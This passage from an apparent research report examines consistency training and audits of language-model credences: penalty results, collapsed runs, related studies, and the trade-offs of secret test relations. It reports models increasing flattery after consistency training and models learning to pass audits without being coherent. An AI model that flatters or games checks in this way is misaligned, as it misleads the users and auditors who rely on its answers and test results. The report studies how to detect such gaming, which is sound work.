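| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72% | 95% | 70% | 91% |

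The penalty cut negation violations about a hundredfold compared with the control, even on statements outside the training data. It didn't clearly improve consistency on conjunctions, but training on facts alone made that consistency worse, so the penalty may have prevented some damage.

The average accuracy of the penalised model doesn't show how much the runs differed. Of the four runs, one became consistent and stayed as accurate as the control, but two fell to chance accuracy on chains of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that in this kind of collapse, the model either gave every statement a credence of 0.5 or gave extreme credences that agreed with each other but were unrelated to the truth. These models would have scored excellently on an audit that tested only negation.

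Adding the Brier score largely fixed this. Eight of the ten new runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, one narrowly missed it and one clearly deteriorated. The Brier score may not explain all of the improvement, because the follow-up also kept the best version from each run, judged on separate questions. In a later test with the Brier score but no penalty, the median negation profit was 0.118, so rewarding accuracy accounts for part of the improvement on negation, but it did not improve agreement between the two formats.

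Other attempts at consistency training have had mixed results. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained a model that looks up documents, rewarding it for giving similar answers to paraphrases of a question. This reward alone raised the share of exactly right answers on the trivia data set TriviaQA from 51.5% to 61.0%, and the model also became more consistent on a data set it had not trained on. For models that process video, *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) warns that rewarding agreement directly can produce outputs that agree but are wrong, such as marking no object in any frame. It therefore fixes the target answers before training, so that the model can't earn the reward by drifting towards an easy answer.

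Training can also strengthen a fault that is itself consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied consistency training to models that researchers had deliberately given various faults. The training reduced some of them, including exploiting flaws in the reward, but increased flattery. They recommend testing for such faults after consistency training as well as before.

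### Keeping some relations secret

The obvious safeguard is to test relations that the developers could not have trained the model on. According to Kaur, one condition for generalising from any safety test is that passing is evidence of a lasting property of the model, rather than of having learned to pass. ArbitrageForecaster transferred poorly to the checks it didn't use, which is a reason to take this condition seriously.

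Testing a model on new statements is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Dragonevskiy evaluated the trained models on new statements, and they still passed because the relation and its wording were familiar. In another experiment, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was trained on negations that used the Russian for "it is not the case that", and the test also tried "it is false that". The median profit was 0.0000076 with the familiar wording and 0.0052 with the new one, which is almost 700 times as large but still far below the control's 0.126. New statements alone would have revealed nothing unusual, whereas the new wording revealed a small loss. In the earlier experiment, the models showed no clear gain on a new relation. An auditor who can keep only a few things secret should therefore start with the relations.

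Secrecy has drawbacks, however. Outsiders can't check a secret test for faulty tuples, which matters most when violations are rare. Sending the questions to a commercial model also reveals them to the company that runs it. And if the auditor replaces the questions every year, a change in the failure rate may come from the questions. Suppose last year's model failed on 5% of last year's tuples and this year's fails on 3% of the new ones. If the old model also fails on 3% of the new tuples, the new model is no better. The auditor can check this only while the old model is still available.

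A published generator with a secret random seed is a partial compromise. Every audit draws from the same population of questions, so failure rates stay comparable apart from sampling error, and nobody can memorise the questions in advance. But developers can run the generator themselves and train on its output. It is probably best to use a published generator for comparisons over time and a separate set of secret relations and wordings to detect training on the checks. If the failure rate falls on the generator's questions but not on the secret set, the improvement is probably narrow. There seems to be no published measurement of how much comparability an audit loses by changing its relations, so the balance between the two sets is a matter of judgement.

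### Agreement, coherence and accuracy

People may take a clean audit to show that the tested answers agree, that the model is coherent in general, or that it is accurate. These claims need different evidence.

To show that the tested answers agree, the auditor needs correctly written tuples and a method that scores all the answers together, because answers can pass every pairwise check and still conflict. The auditor does not need a random sample or secret relations. If the linear program finds a largest guaranteed profit of 0.01 across 500 saved answers, some coherent set of credences lies within 0.01 of all of them. This result is conclusive for those 500 answers, but only for the wording the auditor used and the occasion on which the auditor asked.

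A claim that a model is generally coherent covers questions that nobody has asked it. To support that claim, the auditor needs a random sample from a stated population that includes the wordings and contexts users bring. The auditor also needs tuples that link many answers and some relations that were not used in training. Context matters because irrelevant remarks can make answers less coherent, as Andrews and Sarkar found with forecasts. Even then, the auditor can only put an upper limit on the failure rate in that population.

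Measuring accuracy requires known outcomes, however many consistency checks a model passes. A model that gives 0.9 to each of 300 false statements and 0.1 to each of their negations passes every negation check but is wrong about every statement. For a rough measurement, 100 settled yes/no questions are enough, since the standard error of the share of right answers is then at most five percentage points.
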